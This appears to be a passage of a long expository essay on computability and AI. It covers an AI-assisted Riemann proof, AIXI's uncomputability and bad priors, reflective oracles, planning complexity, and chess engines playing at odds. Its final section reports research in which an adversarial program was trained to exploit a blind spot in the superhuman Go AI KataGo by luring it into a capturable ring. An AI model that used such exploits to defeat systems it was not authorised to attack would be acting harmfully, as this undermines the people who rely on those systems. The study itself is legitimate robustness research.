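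By early December the case for the hypothesis was therefore very strong, but people did not yet fully understand the proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two written versions, each more than a thousand pages long and produced largely with AI, that no one had independently reviewed in full. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize.

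### Why undecidability did not prevent the proof

The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a halting question. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes a 5,372-state machine, built by Yedidia, that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore show that this machine runs forever. Such a proof would not conflict with Turing's theorem, which rules out only a single program that answers the halting question correctly for every machine.

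For any one machine, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" gives the right answer, though we may not know which. A single yes-or-no question therefore cannot be undecidable in Turing's sense, but a particular set of axioms can be too weak to settle it, as ZF is for the behaviour of the 215-state machine. As far as anyone knew before November 2026, the Riemann Hypothesis might have been out of reach in this way, but the proof shows that Lean's axioms are strong enough to settle it.

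If a proof exists, a program that tries every possible proof will eventually find it, but the search can take far too long. An alphabet of 30 characters gives about 10^2954 possible texts of 2,000 characters, far more than Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations for the observable universe. Alpöge and Claude succeeded because they had an analogy to follow, much as the researchers who found Sweden's shortest tour had arguments that eliminated many routes at once. Turing's theorem does not determine how quickly someone with a good idea can find a particular proof.

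It also doesn't help predict when a problem will be solved. According to the newsletter thezvi, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035 a week before the announcement, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before it. These judgements about mathematics and AI were badly wrong, but the errors had no bearing on any theorem about computability.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Lean only has to test whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and that process always ends. This is how the Lean and Mathlib communities could certify an argument in a day even though no person had read it in full.

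Famous successes are a poor guide to what share of mathematical questions AI can answer, because researchers choose which problems to attempt and which results to announce. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* notes that OpenAI posted hundreds of solutions to open problems in October 2026, but not how many problems its systems tried. Busy Beaver machines are a fairer test, since their definition fixes the full list in advance. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (September 2026) reported a clear rise in the number of six-state machines settled and attributed much of it to AI solvers. AI may well settle the remaining six-state machines, including Antihydra, but no program can settle the machines of every size.

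## AIXI, the optimal learner that no computer can run

A learner that knows nothing about its surroundings could try to consider every possibility. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed treating each computer program as a hypothesis about where the learner's data come from. Marcus Hutter created AIXI in 2000 by adding a rule for choosing actions. Some programs run forever without producing anything, so working out what AIXI would do involves deciding whether programs halt, which no program can do in general. AIXI also has faults that would remain even if someone could run it.

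### Solomonoff's prior

We first choose a reference machine, a computer that can run any program. In effect this means choosing a programming language. Programs are strings of binary digits, or bits, and no program is the beginning of another. If we toss a coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular program p, which is |p| bits long, is 2^(−|p|). Solomonoff's prior for some data x is the chance that a program produced this way prints something that begins with x:

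M(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler explanations count for more. The learner calculates the probability that the next symbol is a by dividing M(xa) by M(x). This gives the weight of the programs that print x followed by a, as a share of the weight of all programs whose output begins with x.

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only three programs exist. A 2-bit program that prints 0000… has a weight of 1/4, but its output doesn't match the data, so the learner discards it. A 3-bit program that prints 010101… has a weight of 1/8, and a 5-bit program that prints 0101 and then only 1s has a weight of 1/32. The two remaining programs' weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the learner gives an 80 percent probability that the next bit is 0 and a 20 percent probability that it is 1.

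With all programs included, this method learns quickly. Suppose the data come from a program of length L, and the learner always bets on the more probable bit. Each wrong bet eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the wrong bit held at least that much. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−L), the weight of the true program, so the learner can make at most L mistakes. If a 1,000-bit program produces the data, the learner is wrong at most 1,000 times, however long the data continue.

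A different reference machine changes this bound only slightly. If c extra bits can translate programs from one machine to the other, the learner makes at most L + c mistakes. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a similar result for partly random data. If someone who knew the true probabilities would make E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus an amount that grows like the square root of E.

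### Hutter's rule for choosing actions

AIXI acts as well as predicts. At each step t it takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. The programs now represent environments that take in actions and print percepts. If the agent's lifetime ends at step m, it chooses

a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) Σ_{p: U(p, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^(−|p|)

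The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- The last sum adds the weights of all programs p that would respond to the actions a_1…a_m with exactly the percepts e_1…e_m on the reference machine U. The percepts include those of the past, so any program that conflicts with the agent's experience drops out.
- The bracket adds up the rewards from now until step m.
- Each Σ_e averages over the percepts that might come next, and each max_a picks the best action at that point, given what the agent will have learned by then.
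- The arg max at the front selects the first action of the best plan.

Suppose the agent can press a red or a blue button and only two programs fit its experience. On program A, which has a weight of 1/4, red pays 0.5 and blue pays nothing. On program B, which has a weight of 1/8, red pays 0.5 and blue pays 1. With one press left, red scores 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8) = 0.1875 and blue scores 1 × 1/8 = 0.125, so the agent presses red. (These scores are not true averages, because the weights do not add up to 1, but that does not affect which is higher.)

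With three presses left, pressing red every time scores 1.5 × 3/8 = 0.5625. Suppose the agent tries blue first instead. If A is true, it learns this at once and earns 1 by pressing red twice. If B is true, it presses blue all three times and earns 3. This plan scores 1 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 = 0.625, so the agent presses blue. AIXI explores when it expects the information to gain at least as much reward as exploring loses, even though its rule includes no explicit term for curiosity.

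With two presses left, starting with red and starting with blue both score exactly 0.375, so AIXI may choose either. Ties like this make its actions harder to compute.

### Why no program can compute AIXI's actions

A computer can approach Solomonoff's prior only from below. It can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add each program's weight to a total once its output matches the data x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x), but nobody can tell how much the programs still running will add. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall as the computation continues.

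Suppose a third program, C, has a weight of 1/4 and agrees with B about the payments, but first carries out a long search that may never end. If the search never ends, C contributes nothing, and with one press left the agent should press red. If it does end, blue scores 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375 and red 0.3125, so the agent should press blue. Someone who approximates AIXI by running the programs will get the answer "red" for as long as C is searching, and can't tell whether it will change. A clever argument might settle whether one program's search ends, but AIXI's choice depends on infinitely many programs.

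Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable for any reference machine. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, we could write an environment that runs this program to predict them. The environment gives no reward as long as AIXI acts as predicted, and full reward forever once it deviates. AIXI always does what its own program computes, so it receives no reward and eventually learns to expect almost none.

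But this environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses, with a fixed starting weight w. It has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below w. If total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, AIXI's expected reward for doing something different is therefore at least w. Once its expected reward for carrying on falls below w, the best action is to change course, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's actions. The environment works like the box with two lights that always does the opposite of the prediction.

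The original version of AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter show that, at least on some reference machines, it is not limit computable, so no program that keeps revising its estimates of AIXI's actions is guaranteed to settle on the right ones. One difficulty is that when two actions are exactly equally good, increasingly accurate approximations may switch between them forever.

The other source is the infinite future. The original definition for an agent with no final step counts rewards only in histories that never end, and running a program for a finite time cannot confirm that it will produce percepts forever. The definition also leads to odd choices. For example, this version of AIXI prefers an action that pays a cent, after which the environment continues but never pays again, to one that pays a dollar, after which the environment stops.

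Leike and Hutter fix both problems. They count each reward when it arrives, whether or not the history continues, and they accept any action whose value is within some margin ε of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable, even if the margin shrinks over time. But it is still not computable in general, because they construct a reference machine on which an agent that always stays within 1/9 of the best possible value would have to solve the halting problem. The agent must choose between an action that gives a reward of 1/2 and one that gives a reward of 1 if a given program halts but ends the environment if it doesn't.

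A limit-computable agent is an "anytime algorithm". A user can stop it at any time and take its current advice, which will be nearly right if the agent has run for long enough, but the user can't find out how long that is. Logical inductors have the same drawback. With the original AIXI, the advice might never settle.

Most of this difficulty comes from having to learn the environment. If the agent already knew its environment, and that environment were certain to continue forever, a program could compute actions within any chosen margin of the best.

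### What a silent program means

Programs that stop producing output also make it unclear what AIXI's goal should be. Their weight counts towards the percepts they have printed but not towards any next percept, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. We can't remove these programs, because no algorithm can identify them all.

Some researchers treat the missing probability as a chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong argument for this. They suggest that treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what happens next is just as natural.

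In one example, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the environment before it pays. Successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent should choose action 1. If we rescale the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, the calculation ignores the chance that the environment ends, and always taking action 2 is worth 2.

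A cautious agent that assumes the worst about whatever it doesn't know would agree with the first calculation. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this holds generally when the agent maximizes rewards that are never negative. They also extend AIXI to goals other than collecting rewards, where the choice between the death and ignorance interpretations can matter.

### Bad priors

Even a being that could solve the halting problem might be unwise to act as AIXI does. AIXI's expected reward is the highest possible only when we average over environments using its own weights, which depend on the reference machine. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes in prediction, but Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no such guarantee for action.

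The construction starts with any computable routine, such as always pressing the left button. It adds an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. A suitable reference machine gives this environment about 99 percent of the weight and divides the rest among all the environments an ordinary AIXI would consider. Total reward again lies between 0 and 1, so the agent expects less than 0.01 from departing from the routine. It will therefore keep to the routine as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

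The agent never corrects this belief, because as long as it follows the routine, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same percepts, and their relative weights stay the same. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, and its routine gets one bit in three right. It could get half of them right by tossing a coin, but it never switches.

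They also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. The machine scrambles each action with a random bit from the start of the program, much as a secret key scrambles a message. The environment receives only the scrambled actions, so the agent's choices don't change the probability of what happens, and every action looks equally good to it.

Requiring that a short program can translate between such machines and an ordinary one would not reliably rule them out. With a threshold of 0.01, a program for the ordinary machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Translating in the other direction takes more bits, mainly to describe the routine. The requirement would also leave open which machine to treat as ordinary. Leike and Hutter consider the bad machines unnatural, but they know of no successful definition of a natural one.

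AIXI stops exploring once it no longer expects exploration to increase its reward, so it may never correct a false belief about actions it hasn't tried. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores more, and on average its performance approaches the best possible from its current situation, whatever the reference machine. But it sometimes has to take actions that it expects to be disastrous. It can also meet this performance standard by falling into an inescapable trap, because every action is then equally good.

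*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's exposition of AIXI, explains that no universal agent can be sure of eventually doing as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start. For example, if one of two doors leads to permanent reward and the other to none, an agent that picks the wrong door can't go back and use what it has learned.

The dogmatic prior shows that calling AIXI "optimal" means little until someone has justified the choice of reference machine. The example is artificial, though, and doesn't show that AIXI would behave foolishly with an ordinary programming language.

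### Agents that model one another

AIXI is not computable, but its hypotheses include only environments that programs can generate, so none of them describes a world that contains an AIXI. If two AIXIs met, neither would have a hypothesis that included the other. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and never worries that the game might change them.

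The obvious remedy is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI and show that it can fail to learn even a trivial environment that copies each action back as the next percept. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, it never becomes reliably confident that the next copy will match. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this for deterministic environments. Joint AIXI might never choose the actions that cause the failure, so it is unknown whether the failure would actually occur.

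A more successful approach uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Each question specifies a program, a symbol and a probability p. The oracle answers yes if the program's chance of printing the symbol is above p and no if it is below. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will print 1 with probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle said yes more than half the time, the program would print 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should have said no. Saying yes less than half the time fails for the same reason. But if the oracle says yes exactly half the time, the program prints 1 with probability one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Similarly, a forecast of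 0.5 was correct for the gentler contrarian, who went to parties with probability 1 − p.

AIXI's hypotheses can now include every program that consults the oracle. Their weighted mixture is also such a program. The agent can find its best action by asking the oracle which option has the higher expected reward, with a random choice if they tie. The agent is therefore also a program that consults the oracle, so it can appear in another agent's hypotheses.

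Game theorists call the underlying difficulty the grain of truth problem. Players have a grain of truth if each gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use when all of them choose their best responses. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein published a solution based on reflective oracles in 2016 and showed that one such oracle is limit computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which Leike and Taylor co-wrote, acknowledges that the earlier version did not fully solve the problem as game theorists had posed it, and gives a complete proof.

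In their solution, players who know the rules of a repeated game and learn about each other come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. If the players must also learn the rules, their play still approaches an equilibrium when each picks one hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true.

This does not contradict Wolpert's theorem that two independent devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions. At equilibrium in matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails at random. Each player then knows the other's probabilities exactly but still can't predict the next choice.

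*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions as well as their environment. Such an agent can learn that it resembles others. Suppose it and an exact copy must each decide whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it cooperates. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is rational, since neither choice causes the other.

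Reflective oracles largely solve the problem of mutual modelling. Wyeth and Hutter point out that an anytime algorithm can approximate an AIXI with a limit-computable oracle. No one has proved as strong a result for the original AIXI without allowing a margin of error. But the agent with the oracle still has unlimited time to compute, so the theory barely covers agents that must limit their thinking or consider making themselves faster.

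### Versions that a computer can run

Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, called AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps before every action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward. Among the programs that it has proved never overestimate this reward, AIXItl picks the one with the highest estimate and takes its action. There are about 2^l programs, so the time per action grows as t × 2^l.

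That makes AIXItl computable but unusable in practice. With l = 400, enough for a program of only 50 characters, running one step of every program would take more operations than Lloyd's total for the observable universe. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning (2016)*, Leike's doctoral thesis, also describes a bad prior, the "Gödel prior", that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

Joel Veness and colleagues made a much more practical version of AIXI in 2011. They replaced the set of all programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones. A known algorithm can quickly average over an enormous number of these trees. The agent samples possible futures at random instead of examining them all, and spends more time on the promising ones.

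The same agent learned several small games without being told the rules, including noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker, and rock–paper–scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit. It also improved at a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze, though it still played far from perfectly. These results show that a working learner can be based on AIXI's design. But a context tree cannot represent a rule that depends on something too far in the past, so the agent lacks the generality that makes AIXI universal.

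In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which relies more on prediction than AIXI does. It learns to predict its own future actions, so it has to look only one step ahead when choosing what to do. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, argues that training large neural networks to predict text can be seen as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method that improves with scale. The report adds that this argument is incomplete and that AIXI's theory has not been the main influence on modern AI.

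### Universal AI as the endpoint of intelligence

Genewein and colleagues place AIXI, which they also call universal AI, at the top of a continuum of intelligence, above superintelligence and, below that, human-level AI. They define superintelligence as outperforming large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do, but stress that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They interpret the continuum using a score that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. An agent's score is its average reward across all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones, so AIXI has the highest score by definition.

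It doesn't matter much for this purpose that nothing can reach AIXI. We can say which of two objects is colder even though nothing can reach absolute zero. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can score as close to AIXI as we like. If later rewards count for less and less, a program can store AIXI's first k actions for every possible history in a table and act arbitrarily afterwards. In Norton's terms, AIXI's score is a limit property of computable agents. But the proof doesn't show how to fill in the table, since no program can compute AIXI's actions.

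A more serious problem is that the ranking of agents below AIXI depends on the reference machine. If two agents would act differently in the same situation, we can describe an environment that leads to that situation, then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts like the first and nothing to an agent that acts like the second. A machine that gives this environment enough weight will rank the first agent higher. If we swap the rewards, a machine that gives the new environment enough weight will rank the second agent higher.

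Leike and Hutter show that on some reference machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. An AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum on another. The weights can also leave a gap in the range of possible scores. If they make it nearly certain that the first action leads to permanent reward or permanent failure, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

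Leike and Hutter's results show that the choice of machine matters for agents that act, even in the limit. Genewein and colleagues mention the common view that the choice is irrelevant in the limit, because any machine can simulate any other with a translator of fixed length, though they accept that it may matter in practice. The common view is correct for prediction.

The DeepMind report's better defence is that it doesn't use the score literally. Its definitions of human-level AI and superintelligence refer to human performance, and it suggests restricting the score to tasks that interest people now or might in future. This would make the ranking much more useful, but most comparisons would then depend on the choice of tasks and very little on AIXI.

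An unreachable endpoint therefore provides a way to rank the systems below it once someone has chosen the weights, but it can't justify that choice. It also supports the claim that human performance is not a natural maximum. It doesn't show how much computing each improvement would take, and Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need resources to grow very rapidly for steady gains.

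## The planner that always finds the best plan

AIXI is uncomputable mostly because it has to learn its environment. A planner that knows exactly how its world works, and has to act for only a fixed number of steps, could find the best plan by comparing every possible plan. A planning problem consists of the states the world can be in, actions that change the state, a starting state, and either a goal to reach or rewards to collect. Even a problem with a short description can have an astronomical number of plans, too many to compare in practice.

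### How the possibilities multiply

Suppose a van has to deliver 20 parcels among 10 addresses. The van can be at any of the 10 addresses, and each parcel can be at any of them or in the van, so there are 10 × 11^20 states, or about 7 × 10^21. A computer listing a billion states per second would need more than 200,000 years to list them all. Helmert (2009) explains in *AI Planning* that a program can plan in time polynomial in the number of states, but that the task's description is far shorter than a list of its states.

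If actions have uncertain results, a plan must also cover what to do after each result. Imagine a robot on a grid of 10 by 10 squares that can move in four directions but sometimes slips, and that has ten moves in which to collect rewards. If it always sees which square it is on, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. A program can solve it backwards, by finding the best last move from every square, then the best second-to-last move, and so on. Let V_t(s) be the most reward the robot can expect from step t onwards if it is on square s. Then

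V_t(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′) ]

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that it takes the robot to square s′. With ten steps, 100 squares and four actions, the program evaluates the bracket only 4,000 times.

Now suppose the robot cannot see its square and feels only whether it has bumped into a wall. The problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and the best move may depend on every bump so far. The number of situations the robot can face doubles with each move, from one at the first to 512 at the tenth, for a total of 1,023. Choosing one of four moves for each situation gives 4^1023 possible plans, or about 10^616.

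The robot can summarize its history in a belief state, which lists the probability that it is on each of the 100 squares. The belief state keeps everything in the history that matters for choosing well, but there are infinitely many possible belief states. Even if every probability must be a multiple of one tenth, about 4 × 10^13 remain. Researchers call these difficulties the curse of history and the curse of dimensionality, as Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) explain in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*.

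### Five versions of the problem

A problem is complete for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and a program can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class.

| Planning problem | Complexity | Does this rule out a polynomial-time method? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state, with every state listed in the input | Polynomial time is enough | No |
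| Classical planning, with no uncertainty but only a short description of the states | PSPACE-complete | Only if P ≠ PSPACE |
| One agent with a partial view and a limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | Only if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Two or more agents with separate views and a limited number of steps | NEXP-complete | Yes, unconditionally |
| One agent with a partial view and no limit on the number of steps | Undecidable | Yes, unconditionally |

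Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the results for MDPs and for POMDPs with a limited number of steps in 1987. Bylander proved the result for classical planning in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994). Classical planning involves no chance, but it is harder than solving an MDP because its input is a short description like that of the delivery problem.

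Lecture slides from the University of Basel give a short proof that classical planning is PSPACE-hard. The proof turns any program that uses a limited number of memory cells into a planning task. Simple facts describe the program's situation, such as "the program is in state q", "the program is reading cell 5" and "cell 5 contains 0". Each of the program's rules becomes a set of actions, one for each cell. For example, a rule might make the program write a 1, move right and enter state r when it is in state q and reads a 0. That rule's action for cell 5 is possible only if the three facts above are true. It puts a 1 in cell 5, moves the program to cell 6 and changes its state to r.

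The goal is for the program to output yes. At most one action is possible at any time, so the planner can only follow the program step by step. A plan therefore exists if and only if the program outputs yes. The task description stays short even if the program runs for exponential time, so a fast planner could quickly solve every problem in PSPACE.

Classical planning remains PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026). With one of each, it is at least NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it belongs to NP.

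Sometimes the best plan is too long to carry out. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 64 discs from one peg to another takes at least 2^64 − 1 moves (about 1.8 × 10^19), although a short rule generates all of them.

### Teams and endless futures

Planning for several agents is harder if each sees something different, even when they share a goal and agree on a joint plan in advance. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) prove this in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* with a puzzle about tiles. The puzzle has a floor about a million tiles wide and a million long, a few types of tile, and rules about which types may lie next to each other. Coin tosses pick two positions on the floor. One agent learns the first position, the other learns the second, and each names a type of tile.

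The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, or if they are given neighbouring positions and name tiles that may not lie next to each other. They must also name a particular tile for the corner. They can be certain of never losing a point only if both follow the same valid layout for the entire floor. Finding a perfect joint plan therefore means finding a layout of about a trillion tiles from a short description, which is a NEXP-complete problem. A single agent that knew both positions could name two tiles that fit without having a layout.

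No polynomial-time method can solve a NEXP-complete problem, and the proof does not depend on a conjecture. Bernstein and colleagues expect exact methods to need doubly exponential time in the worst case, which grows like 2^(2^n).

Communication can remove the extra difficulty if it makes every observation public, because the team's problem then becomes a single agent's again (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). But Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication alone did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they studied. If messages carry a penalty, the agents still have to plan when to send them. Goldman and Zilberstein also found that some useful kinds of goal-directed teamwork can be planned in polynomial time.

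With no limit on the number of steps, even a single agent's problem can be undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no program can always determine whether a POMDP without a step limit has a plan worth at least a given amount. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that planning with uncertain actions can be undecidable even if the agent observes nothing. A plan is then a list of actions. A program can try longer and longer lists, but if none is good enough, it may run forever without establishing that.

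This matters less if later rewards count for less. If each step's reward counts 10 percent less than the one before, rewards after the hundredth step make up less than 0.003 percent of the largest possible total. A planner can ignore them and still come very close to the best value, even though the exact comparison is undecidable.

### Settling for a nearly best plan

Approximation does not make planning easy in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, polynomial-time methods cannot guarantee a plan within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best. Some of these results are unconditional, while others rest on conjectures such as P ≠ NP. Considering only plans that use just the latest observation does not make planning easy either. Finding the best such plan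 is NP-hard, and it may be far worse than a plan that uses the whole history.

These are worst-case results. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi look for natural conditions that exclude the worst cases. They point out that the simpler of the 1987 hardness proofs uses a planner that learns nothing about the hidden state, and they assume that observations are informative. If two beliefs about the current state differ by some amount, the observations they predict must differ by at least a fraction γ of that amount. For example, a sensor that reports the robot's true square half the time and a random square otherwise has γ = 1/2.

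When observations are informative, the distant past soon stops mattering. Suppose one robot starts with a correct belief about where it might be and another has no idea, but both then make the same moves and observations. Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected difference between their beliefs after t steps is at most S(1 − γ⁴)^t, where S is the number of states. A planner can therefore ignore all but the recent history and find a nearly best plan in quasipolynomial time, which grows roughly like n^(log n). For n = 100, this is about 2 × 10^13 (using base-2 logarithms), compared with about 10^30 for 2^n.

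The guarantee is still far from practical. For 100 squares and γ = 1/2, the bound falls below 0.01 only after 143 steps. With four moves and 100 possible sensor readings at each step, there are about 10^372 histories of that length, far more than Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations. The past may well stop mattering much sooner, but the theorem does not prove that.

Golowich and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time method exists for these problems if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. If the refutation announced in 2026 is correct, that lower bound no longer follows, but their planning method still works.

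Dobson and colleagues get a similar result from a weaker condition. It requires a rule for guessing the current state from the latest observation that is right with probability at least ρ in every state. If ρ is one half, there is a more than 99 percent chance that at least one of the last seven guesses was right. The planner tracks the probability that each guess is the most recent correct one. A program can check in polynomial time whether a sensor meets this condition, whereas finding the best value of γ is NP-hard. Both conditions concern only the observations, and engineers can often improve a robot's sensors even when they cannot change its environment.

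### Solved and unsolved games

Board games let us compare the theory with measured performance. Theorists study them on boards of any size, because a finite table could in principle list the best move for every position on one fixed board. Bläser and Czerner (2026) explain in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* that generalized chess and Go under Japanese rules are complete for exponential time. The time hierarchy theorem then implies that no polynomial-time program can play them perfectly, whether or not P = NP.

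Small changes to the rules can greatly change how hard a game is to solve. If a long enough stretch without a capture or pawn move counts as a draw, as in real chess, games are short enough that generalized chess is only PSPACE-complete. If no position may ever recur, chess and checkers become complete for exponential space, because players have to take every earlier position into account. It has been an open question for more than 40 years whether the same is true of Go under Chinese rules. Bläser and Czerner prove that it is true for a version of Go in which the input includes a compact record of the earlier positions.

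The theorems don't apply to the ordinary boards. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers by proving that each player can force at least a draw from the starting position. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but the proof took only about 10^14 calculations. To show that a player can hold the draw, a proof needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. Chess has more than 10^40 positions, and nobody has proved whether White can force a win. Even so, the best engines now beat every human player.

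### Playing without a rook

Ordinary matches no longer show how much better chess engines are than people, because people so rarely win or draw against them. Handicap matches, in which the engine starts without one of its pieces, are more informative. Leela Chess Zero (2024), an open-source engine project, reported that a version trained for such games played the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman without one of its knights and won 14 of 18 games, with two draws and two losses.

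The odds have grown since then. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which the engine gave up its queen in return for only a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against it, with three minutes per player and an extra second per move. Only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

Perfect play in the usual sense would not explain these results, because a player who starts a rook down should lose to a perfect opponent whatever they do. A planner that expects perfect replies therefore has no basis for choosing between losing moves. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors, where choosing at random is safe against any opponent but doesn't exploit an opponent's predictable habits. The odds version of Leela does exploit human habits. According to a post in the forum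 discussion *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), it plays the trickiest move rather than the strongest and avoids exchanging pieces unless it has to. The post says this visibly frustrated Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players, and suggests that the style would probably work less well against other engines.

People do much better when they have time to think. In a knight-odds match, the grandmaster Awonder Liang drew four and lost six of the fastest games but won one and drew three of the others (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). Another grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, led a slow knight-odds match 4 to 3 with one game left (Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

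The best test of rook odds in slow chess took place in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which the human players had 90 minutes each, while the engine played at blitz speed in up to 12 games at once. The engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, roughly the level of a strong club player. The report estimates that a slow match would be even at rook odds against an international master rated about 2400, and at knight odds against a grandmaster rated about 2600. In blitz, by contrast, the engine had won 39 of 59 games and lost 9 at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

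The project publishes its own results, and some of the samples are small. But prize money gave the Jerusalem players a reason to try hard, and anyone can replay the games. The games show that an imperfect planner can overcome a large disadvantage against skilled people, and that how large a disadvantage it can overcome depends heavily on how long those people have to think.

### The flaw in KataGo

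A program can be far better than people and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. KataGo is a Go program that plays much better than human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. This training took about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's.

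The adversary won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, in which KataGo explores about 4,000 positions before each move. Yet the adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Exploring more positions helps only partly. With 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

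Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

Complexity theory does not explain this flaw. Wang and colleagues reason that KataGo must have some weaknesses, since perfect Go is out of reach, but those weaknesses did not have to include one that amateurs can easily avoid. KataGo learned by playing against itself. In idealized versions of this method, a program's strategy provably approaches one that no opponent can exploit. This is a limit result, like those about AIXI, so we can't use it to predict how large the gaps will be after finite training.

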